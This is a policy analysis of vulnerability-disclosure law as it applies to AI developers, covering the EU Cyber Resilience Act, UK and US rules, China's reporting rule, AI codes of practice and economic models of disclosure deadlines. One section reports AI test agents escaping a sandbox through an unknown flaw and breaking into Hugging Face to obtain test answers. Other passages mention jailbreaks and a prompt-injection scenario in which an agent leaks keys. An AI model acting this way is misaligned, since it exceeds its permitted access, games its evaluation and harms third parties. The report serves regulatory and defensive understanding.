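A legislature could instead require developers to give defenders access to a powerful model before releasing it, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Glasswing. Defenders would then look for flaws in their own code, which avoids much of the reporting problem. Anthropic says businesses using its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to businesses fixing their own software.

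The benefit of early access depends on who receives it. Large companies can assign staff to handle the results, but a volunteer project may only end up with a longer backlog. If the developer chooses the partners, it may favour its customers over their competitors. Each new partner also increases the risk that people will use the model without permission, as contractors did with Mythos Preview in April. An early-access rule in one country also cannot delay the release of a comparable model from another.

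The head start may also be too short. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about two months after Glasswing began. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Fable 5's safeguards against hacking were meant to preserve some of the defenders' advantage, which is one reason the government reacted sharply to the Amazon jailbreak.

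A fixed waiting period would therefore be a poor rule by itself. A regulator could ask for evidence that the most widely used projects had received the serious findings about their software and had people to deal with them. Someone would have to pay those people. Anthropic already funds outside firms to check reports and supports an open-source programme that helps maintainers process them, but the greatest shortage is still of maintainers to fix the code.

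## Laws that require vulnerability disclosure

Several governments already require companies to "disclose" vulnerabilities, but the word covers three separate duties. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a coding assistant send out its users' passwords. If the company must publish a disclosure policy, the researcher can look up where to report the flaw and what to expect. If the company must notify an authority of flaws, it has to tell a government about this one, though in the EU only once attackers are using it. A duty to report incidents applies once something has gone wrong, such as the theft of the passwords.

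### Duties to have a disclosure policy

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), has the widest reach of these laws. It covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network and that a business supplies in the EU, even free of charge. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers of these products must "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Every product must come with a contact for reporting vulnerabilities and directions to the policy.

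ISO/IEC 29147 requires little more than a contact for vulnerability reports, but the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also regulates what the manufacturer does about a flaw. The manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" in light of the risk, and normally provide security updates for free. Once an update is available, it must publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected products and what users should do. In justified cases, it can delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. It must handle vulnerabilities throughout the product's support period. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that this period is at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

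The act requires repairs "without delay" but sets no deadline in days, and its rules on handling vulnerabilities don't protect people who report them from lawsuits. Member states couldn't easily add a repair deadline, because they can't impose further cybersecurity requirements on the sale of these products. They could presumably still change their own hacking laws to protect researchers, and public bodies can require more of the products they buy.

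The CRA also puts a limited duty on finders. A manufacturer that discovers a flaw in a component of its product must tell whoever maintains that component and share any fix it has written. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the manufacturer should use the maintainer's reporting process and doesn't have to report a flaw the maintainer already knows about. From December 2027, an AI developer that shipped curl inside a coding agent would have to report a flaw its model found in that version of curl and share any patch it had written. The duty wouldn't cover projects that Anthropic scans but doesn't build into a product.

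The UK has a narrower law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose requirements took effect on April 29, 2024. It covers consumer devices that connect to the internet or a home network, such as phones, cameras and smart speakers. The manufacturer must publish at least one contact for reporting security problems and state when the reporter will get an acknowledgement and later updates. This information must be in English, free, and available without giving personal details. The rules don't require the manufacturer to fix the flaw, publish it or refrain from suing the reporter. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

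The most detailed US mandate applies to federal agencies. Binding Operational Directive 20-01, which the cybersecurity agency CISA issued in September 2020, gave civilian federal agencies 180 days to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The policy must list the systems in scope, the kinds of testing allowed, how to send a report and when to expect a reply. The agency must also commit not to recommend or pursue legal action over good-faith research. It can't require reporters to identify themselves or accept reports only from US citizens, and it can ask them to delay publication only for a reasonable, limited time.

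| | Cyber Resilience Act | UK product rules | BOD 20-01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Makers of connected hardware and software sold in the EU | Makers of connected consumer devices | US civilian federal agencies |
| **Contact for reports** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **When the reporter will hear back** | No set period | The company must state one | The agency must state one |
| **Safe harbour** | None in the handling rules | None | Required |
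| **Repair** | "Without delay" | Not required | Agencies set their own targets |
| **Publication** | By the manufacturer, after an update | Not required | Reporters may publish after a reasonable wait |

BOD 20-01 is the best for researchers, and its schedule would also suit AI developers. Agencies could start with a few systems, but they had to add at least one every 90 days and cover everything accessible from the internet after two years. An AI developer could start with its website and add its agents and models over time. But the directive doesn't bind private companies, and the UK rules apply to AI mainly when it comes inside a device, so the CRA matters most for an AI developer that sells only software.

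### The EU's 24-hour clock

The CRA's notification duty began on September 11, 2026, 15 months before its rules on handling vulnerabilities. A manufacturer must notify the authorities when it learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. A flaw that a researcher reports before anyone has used it in an attack doesn't trigger the duty.

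For an exploited vulnerability, there are three steps:

| Step | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The manufacturer, the product and the EU countries where it is known to be available |
| Full notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, measures taken, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | A full description, the severity and impact, details of the fix, and anything known about the attacker |

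A severe incident has the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the second notice.

The deadlines for the early warning and full notification run from when the manufacturer becomes aware that someone is exploiting a flaw. The European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), a draft from March, treats a manufacturer as aware once an initial assessment gives it "a reasonable degree of certainty" of the exploitation. If a customer complains on Monday, October 5, and the company's engineers are reasonably sure by noon on Wednesday, the early warning is due by noon on Thursday and the full notification by noon on Saturday. If a fix comes out on October 20, the final report is due by November 3.

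A slow investigation delays all of these dates. The guidance calls for prompt action, but *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent site cyberresilienceact.eu, notes that the official reporting platform doesn't record when a company became aware of an exploited flaw, so the company has to prove that from its own files. The final deadline also never arrives if nobody finds a fix or mitigation, though officials can ask for an interim report.

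Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues point out in *Get Ready* that the notification duty doesn't strictly require a company to fix what it reports. The duty to fix takes effect with the rest of the act in December 2027. Authorities usually won't publish the notices, but the manufacturer must inform affected users, and officials may do so if it is too slow. The act also provides that merely filing a notice doesn't increase a company's liability, which could ease some of the worry that written reports invite lawsuits.

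### China's 48-hour rule and the fear of spying

China's rule covers far more flaws because it applies whether or not anyone is exploiting them. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 1, 2021, require companies that supply hardware or software in China to report a vulnerability to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must include the product's name and version and the flaw's technical characteristics, likely harm and scope. Since few companies can fix a flaw in two days, the ministry will often have these details before users have a patch.

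The regulations also restrict researchers, who generally can't publish a flaw before the supplier has a fix or give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the supplier. A researcher in China who found a jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could tell each developer, but sending it to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC could break the law if the jailbreak counted as a vulnerability in a network product. That would rule out the kind of coordination CERT/CC carried out in the 2025 jailbreak case.

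Critics fear that a government will use such reports to break into other people's systems before anyone can patch them. In China, the ministry passes reports to the Ministry of Public Security and the national emergency response centre, and outsiders can't check where they go next. Soghoian had a similar worry about the NSA receiving Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings on cryptography. In October 2023, dozens of security experts warned the EU in an open letter that the draft CRA would give many government agencies access to a running list of unfixed flaws. They thought agencies could misuse the list for surveillance, criminals could steal it, and companies might become less willing to accept reports from researchers.

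Telling a government about a vulnerability also has benefits. The government can warn hospitals and power companies that use the product, notice that attacks on several vendors are related, and inform users if the manufacturer doesn't. These benefits are largest when attacks have already begun.

The final version of the CRA reduces the danger in several ways. The manufacturer files its notice on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The notice goes first to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its cybersecurity decisions. That team normally shares it with the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available, and ENISA normally sees it at once. In exceptional circumstances, the team can delay sharing the notice, for instance during a coordinated disclosure. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting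 Platform Factsheet* refers manufacturers to a separate 2026 regulation for the conditions. If further sharing would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA may at first receive only general information.

Still, a notice about a program sold throughout the EU could reach 27 national teams, any of which could leak it. The best protection is probably that the first two notices can leave out most of the detail. A manufacturer can describe the "general nature" of a flaw without explaining how to exploit it, and must give a full description only after a fix or mitigation exists. At least one attacker also already knows about any flaw that must be reported, so withholding it from the authorities wouldn't keep it secret. China's rule has neither of these features. A law that required AI developers to notify a government of every unfixed flaw would have the same weakness as China's rule, whichever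 government received the notices.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover AI products?

The Commission published its final, non-binding guidance on the CRA in July 2026. Orrick reports that the Commission may address the CRA's relationship to the AI Act later. For now, AI developers have to apply general tests, which give different results for an installable coding agent, a website chatbot and publicly downloadable model weights.

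The coding agent is the clearest case of a product under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), because users download it and run it on their own computers, it connects to a network, and the developer supplies it commercially. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* summarizes the main test as where the software runs.

Most of the agent's work happens on the developer's servers, which the act covers if they count as "remote data processing". Servers count if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without them and the manufacturer designed the software they run or had it built to order. An agent can't write code without its model, so a developer that runs its own model appears to meet both conditions.

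Developers might dispute whether the model behind an AI agent is part of the product. The March draft gives two relevant examples. In the first, a bank's mobile app sends requests to an interface on the bank's servers, which passes them to the ledger that records payments. The interface is part of the product but the ledger isn't, because the app never communicates with it directly. In the second, a robot sends camera images to a cloud service, which calculates where an object is and sends back commands. That service is part of the product. The agent's model is more like the robot's cloud service, because it works out what the agent should do next and sends back instructions, though a developer might argue that the model sits behind an interface, like the ledger. If another company built the agent and rented access to the model, the model would instead resemble an outside component, whose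 risks the agent's manufacturer must assess.

Even on the broader reading, the act doesn't cover everything an AI developer has to secure. Its requirements for remote processing don't extend to the security of the manufacturer's whole network, and the Commission excludes internal systems such as those used to build software. The act almost certainly wouldn't cover the cluster where a developer trains its next model, or the copies of the weights stored there.

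Prompt injection would be the hardest flaw to deal with. According to the law firm CMS, the act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover it. If attackers hid instructions on a web page and an agent followed them and leaked a customer's keys, the manufacturer would probably have 24 hours to send an early warning. But attackers can reword the instructions endlessly. A company could treat every successful version as a new vulnerability and file constantly, or treat them all as one it has already reported and never file again. Regulators will have to decide how different an attack must be to count as a new vulnerability.

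From December 2027, manufacturers also have to release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment shows this is relevant. No developer can promise that an agent will resist every prompt injection. According to Orrick, the guidance accepts that some risk will remain, but a manufacturer that can't reduce the risk enough may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For a coding agent, that could mean asking the user before it runs a command or sends a file. Requiring this kind of change is more sensible than requiring a patch, because it limits the damage when an attack succeeds.

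The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only in a browser. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explain that standalone online services aren't products with digital elements. They may come under NIS 2, the EU directive on critical services, which covers larger cloud providers. But if the company also offers the chatbot as a phone app, the app is a product and the servers it depends on may count as part of it. The company could then have to report a flaw in those servers under the act, but wouldn't have to report a flaw in the website alone. This difference makes little sense to someone who uses both for the same purpose, and it gives the company a small reason to steer people towards the website.

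It isn't clear that the act applies to downloadable weights. It defines software as the part of a system that consists of "computer code", and the March draft describes code as instructions that a computer executes directly or after translation. Weights are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations. Someone could reasonably argue that they are data, or that they count as software because the program needs them as much as its instructions. Developers usually release some code with the weights, and that code is easier to classify.

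Even if weights count as software, the law applies only if the developer has placed them on the EU market. Publishing open-source code for free in a public repository generally doesn't count. To qualify for this exemption, the software must have openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone use, change and redistribute it. Some well-known models may not qualify because their licences restrict who may use them or for what. A company that gives away software to make money from another service may also be placing it on the market. This could apply to a developer that publishes its weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers, depending on how closely the two are connected.

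An organisation that isn't a manufacturer but supports open-source software for commercial use may be a "steward", which has lighter duties. The definition, reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires sustained support for the software and a role in keeping it viable. A foundation that maintained an open model could qualify, but a laboratory that uploaded weights once and gave no further support probably wouldn't. Stewards have to report exploited flaws only to the extent that they are involved in developing the software.

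A company that builds downloaded weights into its own product becomes responsible for that product and would have to report a flaw in the weights to whoever maintains them. This duty works well when the maintainer can release a new version, but poorly when nobody maintains the weights any longer.

### Disclosure rules written for AI

Rules written for AI avoid some of these problems of definition, but most are voluntary. The strongest is Measure 3.5 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which mainly concerns monitoring a model after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, and can't retaliate against them for testing the models or publishing what they find. The ban covers technical retaliation as well as legal action, so a developer presumably couldn't close an evaluator's account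 in response. Most companies' own safe harbours lack that protection.

In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published disclosure procedure. That procedure can't let the developer delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer period is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase systemic risk.

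Thirty business days is about six weeks, close to what Anthropic will give other companies from January 2027. Anthropic's policy for outside researchers sets no time limit. The exception could justify keeping a working prompt secret for a long time, but it could hardly justify withholding the number of jailbreaks that testers found. A company could still argue that bounty participants aren't "independent external evaluators", and a researcher who tests a public chatbot without any arrangement with the developer may not count as one. The measure would be more useful if it protected anyone who followed the developer's published procedure.

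The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, covers more organisations. Its 13 principles apply to companies that develop AI systems and to those that operate them. Both are supposed to publish "a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". Under the code, developers should also plan for security risks that they can't remove with an update. This suits jailbreaks better than a simple duty to patch would. But the code is voluntary and sets no deadlines for replying or publishing.

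ETSI, a European standards organisation, used the UK code as the basis for EN 304 223, a standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems. The standard carries over the code's disclosure policy and organises its requirements by stage, from design to the end of a system's life. A standard is easier to write into contracts and audits than a government code. The CRA also presumes that products comply if they follow standards the EU has formally cited, but cyberresilienceact.eu reported that the EU had cited none by late July 2026.

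The US has only draft guidance, NIST's AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second version came out in January 2025, and there was still no final version in late August 2026, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Practice 6.4 recommends a disclosure policy, a safe harbour for outside researchers who act in good faith, and support for researchers the developer has vetted. NIST also suggests giving "verified organizations and developers" early access to models that can find vulnerabilities. disclose.io worries that independent researchers will be the last to qualify, and wants developers to publish their definition of "vetted". That seems a modest request, since many researchers who find serious flaws work alone.

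### Incident laws and the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model in a sandbox without internet access, with the usual safety classifiers turned off. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

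OpenAI published its account voluntarily, and US law may not have required it to report anything. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically, but only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the four kinds of incident in the definition require actual harm, ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

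The fourth kind doesn't require harm. The model must have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents evaded its restrictions, but the public doesn't know whether they tried to hide this. They may have used every available method to finish the task, which isn't necessarily deception. The break-in happened during a hacking test, but as far as is known, OpenAI hadn't designed the test to make the agents attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the last condition is the hardest to meet, because the incident fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

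A regulator could fairly argue against them on that point. The states' definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if they could cause harm on that scale. An agent that escapes a sandbox and breaks into a real company is evidence that a future agent could do the same to a hospital. But the company decides first whether an incident meets the conditions, and for each condition it can give a plausible reason for staying silent.

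Under this definition, the theft of a frontier model's weights also wouldn't be a reportable incident if nobody had yet been hurt. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but a weakness that a researcher found before anyone exploited it wouldn't fit the definition.

Other US laws fill only part of the gap. In a Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) list the main ones. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about its security. None of these laws generally requires a developer to report that its model behaved dangerously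 in a test.

EU rules might have required a report. Signatories of the EU code agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model to the AI Office within five days of learning about it, even if nobody was hurt. This commitment fits the intrusion much better than the state definitions do, although OpenAI could argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers internal tests. The CRA's notification duty hadn't begun in July and might not have applied anyway, because it covers flaws exploited by a "malicious actor" and it is unclear whether an AI agent that breaks in to pass a test is one.

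Arnold and Llerena want laws to require companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, whether or not they cause harm. Their best argument is that investigators often need the details in a report to tell whether a model was deceptive. A broad duty could discourage companies from testing their models thoroughly, since they would report only what they find. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum testing requirements and let companies combine less urgent cases in periodic reports, with some reported anonymously.

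Broader triggers would still leave state officials with little information, because the current laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary. Broader triggers also wouldn't help the users of the software whose unknown flaw let the agents out of the sandbox. Those users needed someone to tell the software's maker about the flaw, which an incident report to a state office doesn't do.

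## When a disclosure deadline speeds up repair

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to fix flaws "without delay", which leaves them and their regulators to argue about how long a repair should take. Economists ask who bears the losses from delay. While a flaw stays open, users suffer most of the damage, but the vendor pays for the repair and decides when to finish it. A deadline that ends in publication increases the vendor's own losses from waiting.

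### A worked example

The figures in this illustration are invented. Suppose that finishing a repair by day *t* costs the vendor $900,000/*t*, so halving the time doubles the cost. Until then, users lose $1,000 a day to attackers who already know about the flaw. The total cost to everyone is:

900,000/*t* + 1,000*t*

The total is lowest on day 30, when the saving from waiting one more day, 900,000/*t*², equals the $1,000 that users lose that day. The repair and the losses then come to $30,000 each.

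The vendor bears only part of the users' losses, for example through refunds. If its share is a quarter, it weighs the saving from a slower repair against $250 a day in losses and finishes on day 60. The delay cuts the vendor's own costs from $37,500 to $30,000 but raises the total for everyone from $60,000 to $75,000.

Now suppose a coordinator promises to publish the flaw on day 30 if the vendor hasn't fixed it. More attackers would then learn about it, multiplying daily losses by *m*. Each day past the deadline would cost the vendor $250*m*. The first day of delay saves the vendor almost $1,000, so it meets the deadline only if losses at least quadruple. A vendor that bore a tenth of the losses would meet it only if they rose at least tenfold.

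| Daily losses after day 30 | Day of repair | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (no publication) | 60 | $75,000 |
| Double | 42 | $76,100 |
| Triple | 35 | $69,900 |
| Quadruple or more | 30 | $60,000 |

If losses only double, the vendor finishes the repair 18 days sooner, but the total cost is still slightly higher because users face 12 days of heavier attacks. Here the deadline lowers the total cost only if losses rise to more than 2.25 times their earlier level. At four times or more, the threat of disclosure alone gets the vendor to fix the flaw by the deadline, so nobody has to publish it unfixed.

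The right date also depends on the flaw. If the repair cost four times as much, the best date would be day 60, and a vendor without a deadline would take until day 120. Publication on day 30 would quadruple losses and still get the repair done by day 60, but users would spend a month exposed to a published flaw, and the total cost would rise from $150,000 to $210,000. Extensions for vendors that are making progress avoid some of this harm, but a statute that set the same number of days for every flaw would regularly cause it.

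Legal liability can also put pressure on the vendor. Suppose that after day 30 nobody published the method, but the law made the vendor compensate users for half their losses instead of a quarter. The vendor would again finish on day 42, and the total would be about $63,600, about $12,500 less than when publication doubled the losses.

### When no complete fix exists

Suppose the flaw in the example is a jailbreak, which developers can rarely fix completely, and the best available repair stops 75% of the losses. Without a disclosure deadline, the vendor would finish the repair on day 69, and users would still lose $250 a day after that.

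If the coordinator publishes the method on day 30 and losses quadruple, the vendor finishes the repair on day 35. But attacks that get past the repair also quadruple, so users still lose $1,000 a day, as much as before publication, and no later patch ends these losses. The deadline halves the repair time but leaves users worse off for as long as attackers keep using the method.

An AI developer's share of the losses may also be very small. The victims of a jailbreak that helps with hacking are mostly people who have never dealt with the company, so they can't cancel a subscription or ask for a refund. For such flaws, a law would do better to set a deadline for a notice that leaves out the method, and to use fines to press developers to make repairs.

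### Two published models

Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled the deadline as a game between a vendor, which chooses when to release a patch, and a social planner, who chooses how long to keep the flaw secret. They found that the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, and that the planner should shorten the secret period to make the vendor patch sooner. In some cases the vendor releases the patch exactly when the period ends, as in the last row of the table.

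They also found that a longer secret period doesn't always produce a better patch, in response to the objection that hurried vendors write bad ones. Bad patches are still a problem. *SoK*, a review of AI's effect on vulnerability research (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

In another extension of the model, some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance by turning off a feature. Publication then does less harm, so the planner can set an earlier date. But users who can't protect themselves may suffer more, and the total cost sometimes rises.

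Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), in *Network Security*, asked whether the law should require a company to disclose flaws. In their model, the company discloses a flaw and issues an update at the same time. The update protects only customers who install it, while the disclosure helps attackers work out how to attack the rest. A duty to disclose can therefore lower welfare when attackers would probably have missed the flaw and many customers don't update.

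In a second invented example, a company has 1,000 customers, each of whom would lose $100 in an attack, and 700 of them install updates promptly. If the company discloses the flaw and attackers use it against the other 300, the loss is $30,000. If it stays silent, all 1,000 customers are exposed and the loss would be $100,000, but only if attackers find the flaw themselves. Silence therefore costs less on average if the chance of that is below 30%.

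*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* reaches a similar result using a game-theoretic model of vendors, users and a hacker. In the model, disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker's cost of searching for unknown flaws is low.

This argument against compulsory disclosure is much weaker for a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers than for a coding agent that people download, because the chatbot's users have no update to install. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for such downloaded software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines in large organisations.

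### How vendors respond to deadlines

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) is the best-known test of whether publication speeds up repair. It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate the chance that a vendor without a patch would release one at any given moment. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. For a vendor with a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40.

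Open-source vendors patched faster than others, and vendors in general patched severe flaws faster. They were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, perhaps because those flaws mattered less or because CERT/CC had better contacts. A second dataset gave consistent results. But disclosure was not assigned at random. People may publish a flaw early because attackers are already using it, in which case the vendor would have hurried anyway and the true effect of disclosure would be smaller than estimated.

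Project Zero attaches a deadline to every vulnerability report. A vendor that misses the deadline without an extension also loses the 30 days of secrecy that normally follow a fix.

| Reports | Total | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed in the next 14 days | Later or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four and a half years to 2019 | 1,434 | 1,224 (85%) | 174 | 36 |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 9 | 5 |
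| 2026, deadline passed by November 3 | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 | 6 |

The oldest figures are Google's own, as quoted in AskWoody's *Google Project Zero*. The others come from counting the entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* and its 2026 successor. The 2025 count leaves out one report that was closed without a fix time. The 2026 count leaves out recent reports whose deadlines had not yet passed, because counting only those already fixed would make repairs look faster than they are.

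Schoen (2022) reported that vendors had fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero sent them under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021. They had declined to fix another 14, and eight more were overdue.

Most vendors can clearly fix flaws within 90 days, whereas many fixes took more than six months before Project Zero set deadlines. This suggests that deadlines speed up repair but doesn't prove it, because software companies also got better at shipping updates during those years, and Project Zero has no similar flaws that it reported without a deadline to compare.

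In 2026, vendors fixed 20 of the 46 flaws within 42 days, only two in the next four weeks, and then 15 between day 70 and day 89. Some vendors seem to have aimed for the deadline, although six of those 15 repairs came in two batches from Samsung and may instead reflect its update schedule. Repair times for the open-source projects were consistent with the 2010 study. The developers of FreeType, which draws text on screens, fixed four flaws within four days each, and the Linux kernel's developers fixed five in 7 to 31 days each.

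A disclosure deadline doesn't make every company repair flaws faster. According to Project Zero, five of the six flaws that were overdue on November 3 were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two of them had been open for 231 days. The threat of publication doesn't reliably speed up repairs at Google, even though it comes from Google's own researchers, so a legislature shouldn't expect it to work on every AI developer.

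Vendors would also have to change their habits to meet the shorter deadlines Project Zero has announced. Vendors fixed only 21 of the 46 flaws within 60 days, the limit from February 2027, and only 15 within 30 days, the limit from January 2028. Vendors that now aim for day 89 may aim for day 59 instead. Those that already need the full 90 days will leave more users exposed to published flaws, as in the example of the expensive repair.

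### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Both economic models, like Rauch's defence of Bugtraq, depend on how likely attackers are to find a flaw on their own. If they are very unlikely to find it, an embargo can run for months at little risk, and publishing an unfixed flaw is a serious step. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of this likelihood.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined a private stockpile of about 200 flaws that no one had reported to the software's makers. CyberScoop reported that outsiders had discovered 0.87% of such a stockpile after 90 days and about 5.7% after a year. Even after 14 years, the figure was only 40%. On average, a flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public.

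Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, instead looked for duplicate reports in software makers' records. They collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7% of them to the maker. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In one famous case, two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within a few days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for about three years.

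These figures come from a version that Herr and colleagues corrected in October 2017. In July, they had suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws that attackers used each year. But their Chrome data included duplicates that Google's testing software had generated and repeat reports from the same person. Removing these lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. They also dropped the section on government stockpiles.

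The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. People who keep flaws for attacks have reason to prefer ones that others won't find, while researchers who report flaws for credit or a bounty often search the same popular programs with the same tools. RAND's sample was also small, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that it shows only how often secret flaws became public. If a foreign intelligence agency had found a flaw and kept it secret, RAND would have counted it as undiscovered, and Herr and colleagues couldn't detect such discoveries either.

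Duplicate reports are the better guide to how often flaws reported through a company's disclosure process are rediscovered, since the same kind of people file both. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first report, so even a 30-day deadline would have come too late to prevent them. A company that wants to protect users from rediscovery has to fix the flaw in days.

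### Whether AI has raised the rate

Lbath and colleagues point out that the usual 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that flaws are hard to find, so a second finder is unlikely to appear before the fix. Several maintainers think this is no longer true. In April 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix (greg k-h, 2026). In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

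If attackers were as likely to find a flaw as Samba's reporters are, the company with 1,000 customers should no longer stay silent. Silence would cost it an average of $5,700 at RAND's yearly rate, $12,700 at the overall rate in *Taking Stock*, and about $33,000 at Samba's rate, compared with $30,000 for disclosure. But people who report flaws aren't attackers, and Bagnall was giving an impression of one project rather than a count.

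Another participant in the same discussion reported a different experience in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). They had sent about a dozen flaws to one major project, which had not called any of them invalid or a duplicate. They added that duplicates would at least show maintainers which flaws to fix first. Repeating the 2017 duplicate count on 2026 data would provide better evidence than these anecdotes, but nobody seems to have done so.

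*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models less capable than the leading ones could rediscover flaws that an AI system had found in real software. The models were given the vulnerable files, and a report counted only if it identified the same flaw, not a similar one in the same file. The models found most of the flaws again, but never in a single run. Repeated scans helped, and using different models helped more, because each missed different things. An attacker would have a harder task without being told which files to search. Even so, the result suggests that anyone willing to pay for several scans with ordinary models could find a flaw that one model has already found.

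Attack records show a smaller change. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. Most disclosed flaws are never used in a known attack, so the example with 1,000 customers, which assumes that attackers exploit every flaw, fits only the flaws they find most useful.

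Attackers may be getting faster at exploiting the flaws they do use. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports from the same data that the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80 in a year. Lbath and colleagues compared a decade of public records and found no noticeable shift in that interval so far. They also found no noticeable shift in the time from report to fix across about 1,400 coordinated disclosures, even though the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. The two analyses may differ because they use different attack records. About 23% of the attacks in VulnCheck's data began on or before the day of disclosure, when a deadline could no longer help.

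The worked example gives a rough idea of how large a change AI would have to cause to justify the new deadlines. In that example, the best repair date is the square root of the ratio of repair cost to daily losses, so daily losses have to quadruple to halve the best repair time. If 90 days was right in the past, a 30-day deadline would be right once daily losses had risen ninefold relative to the cost of repair. No published measurement shows a change that large. But 90 days may have been too long to begin with, and AI can also make patches cheaper to write.

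Bagnall also gives a reason to keep coordinating fixes even if secrecy fails, which is that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that everyone who ships the affected software needs to release the fix at the same time. How much this matters depends on how people install updates. Bagnall has colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades of a large cloud system, while their own workstations update curl automatically. A deadline that suits curl could leave the operators of the cloud system with a published flaw and months of work before they can install the fix.

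## What happened where disclosure became compulsory

A disclosure law reduces harm only if companies publish a policy, outsiders send them reports, the companies fix flaws sooner than they otherwise would have, and fewer attacks succeed as a result. Any of these steps can fail. A company may publish a contact address that nobody monitors, or hurry to fix flaws that no attacker would have used. Compliance with a disclosure law is therefore weak evidence that the law made anyone safer.

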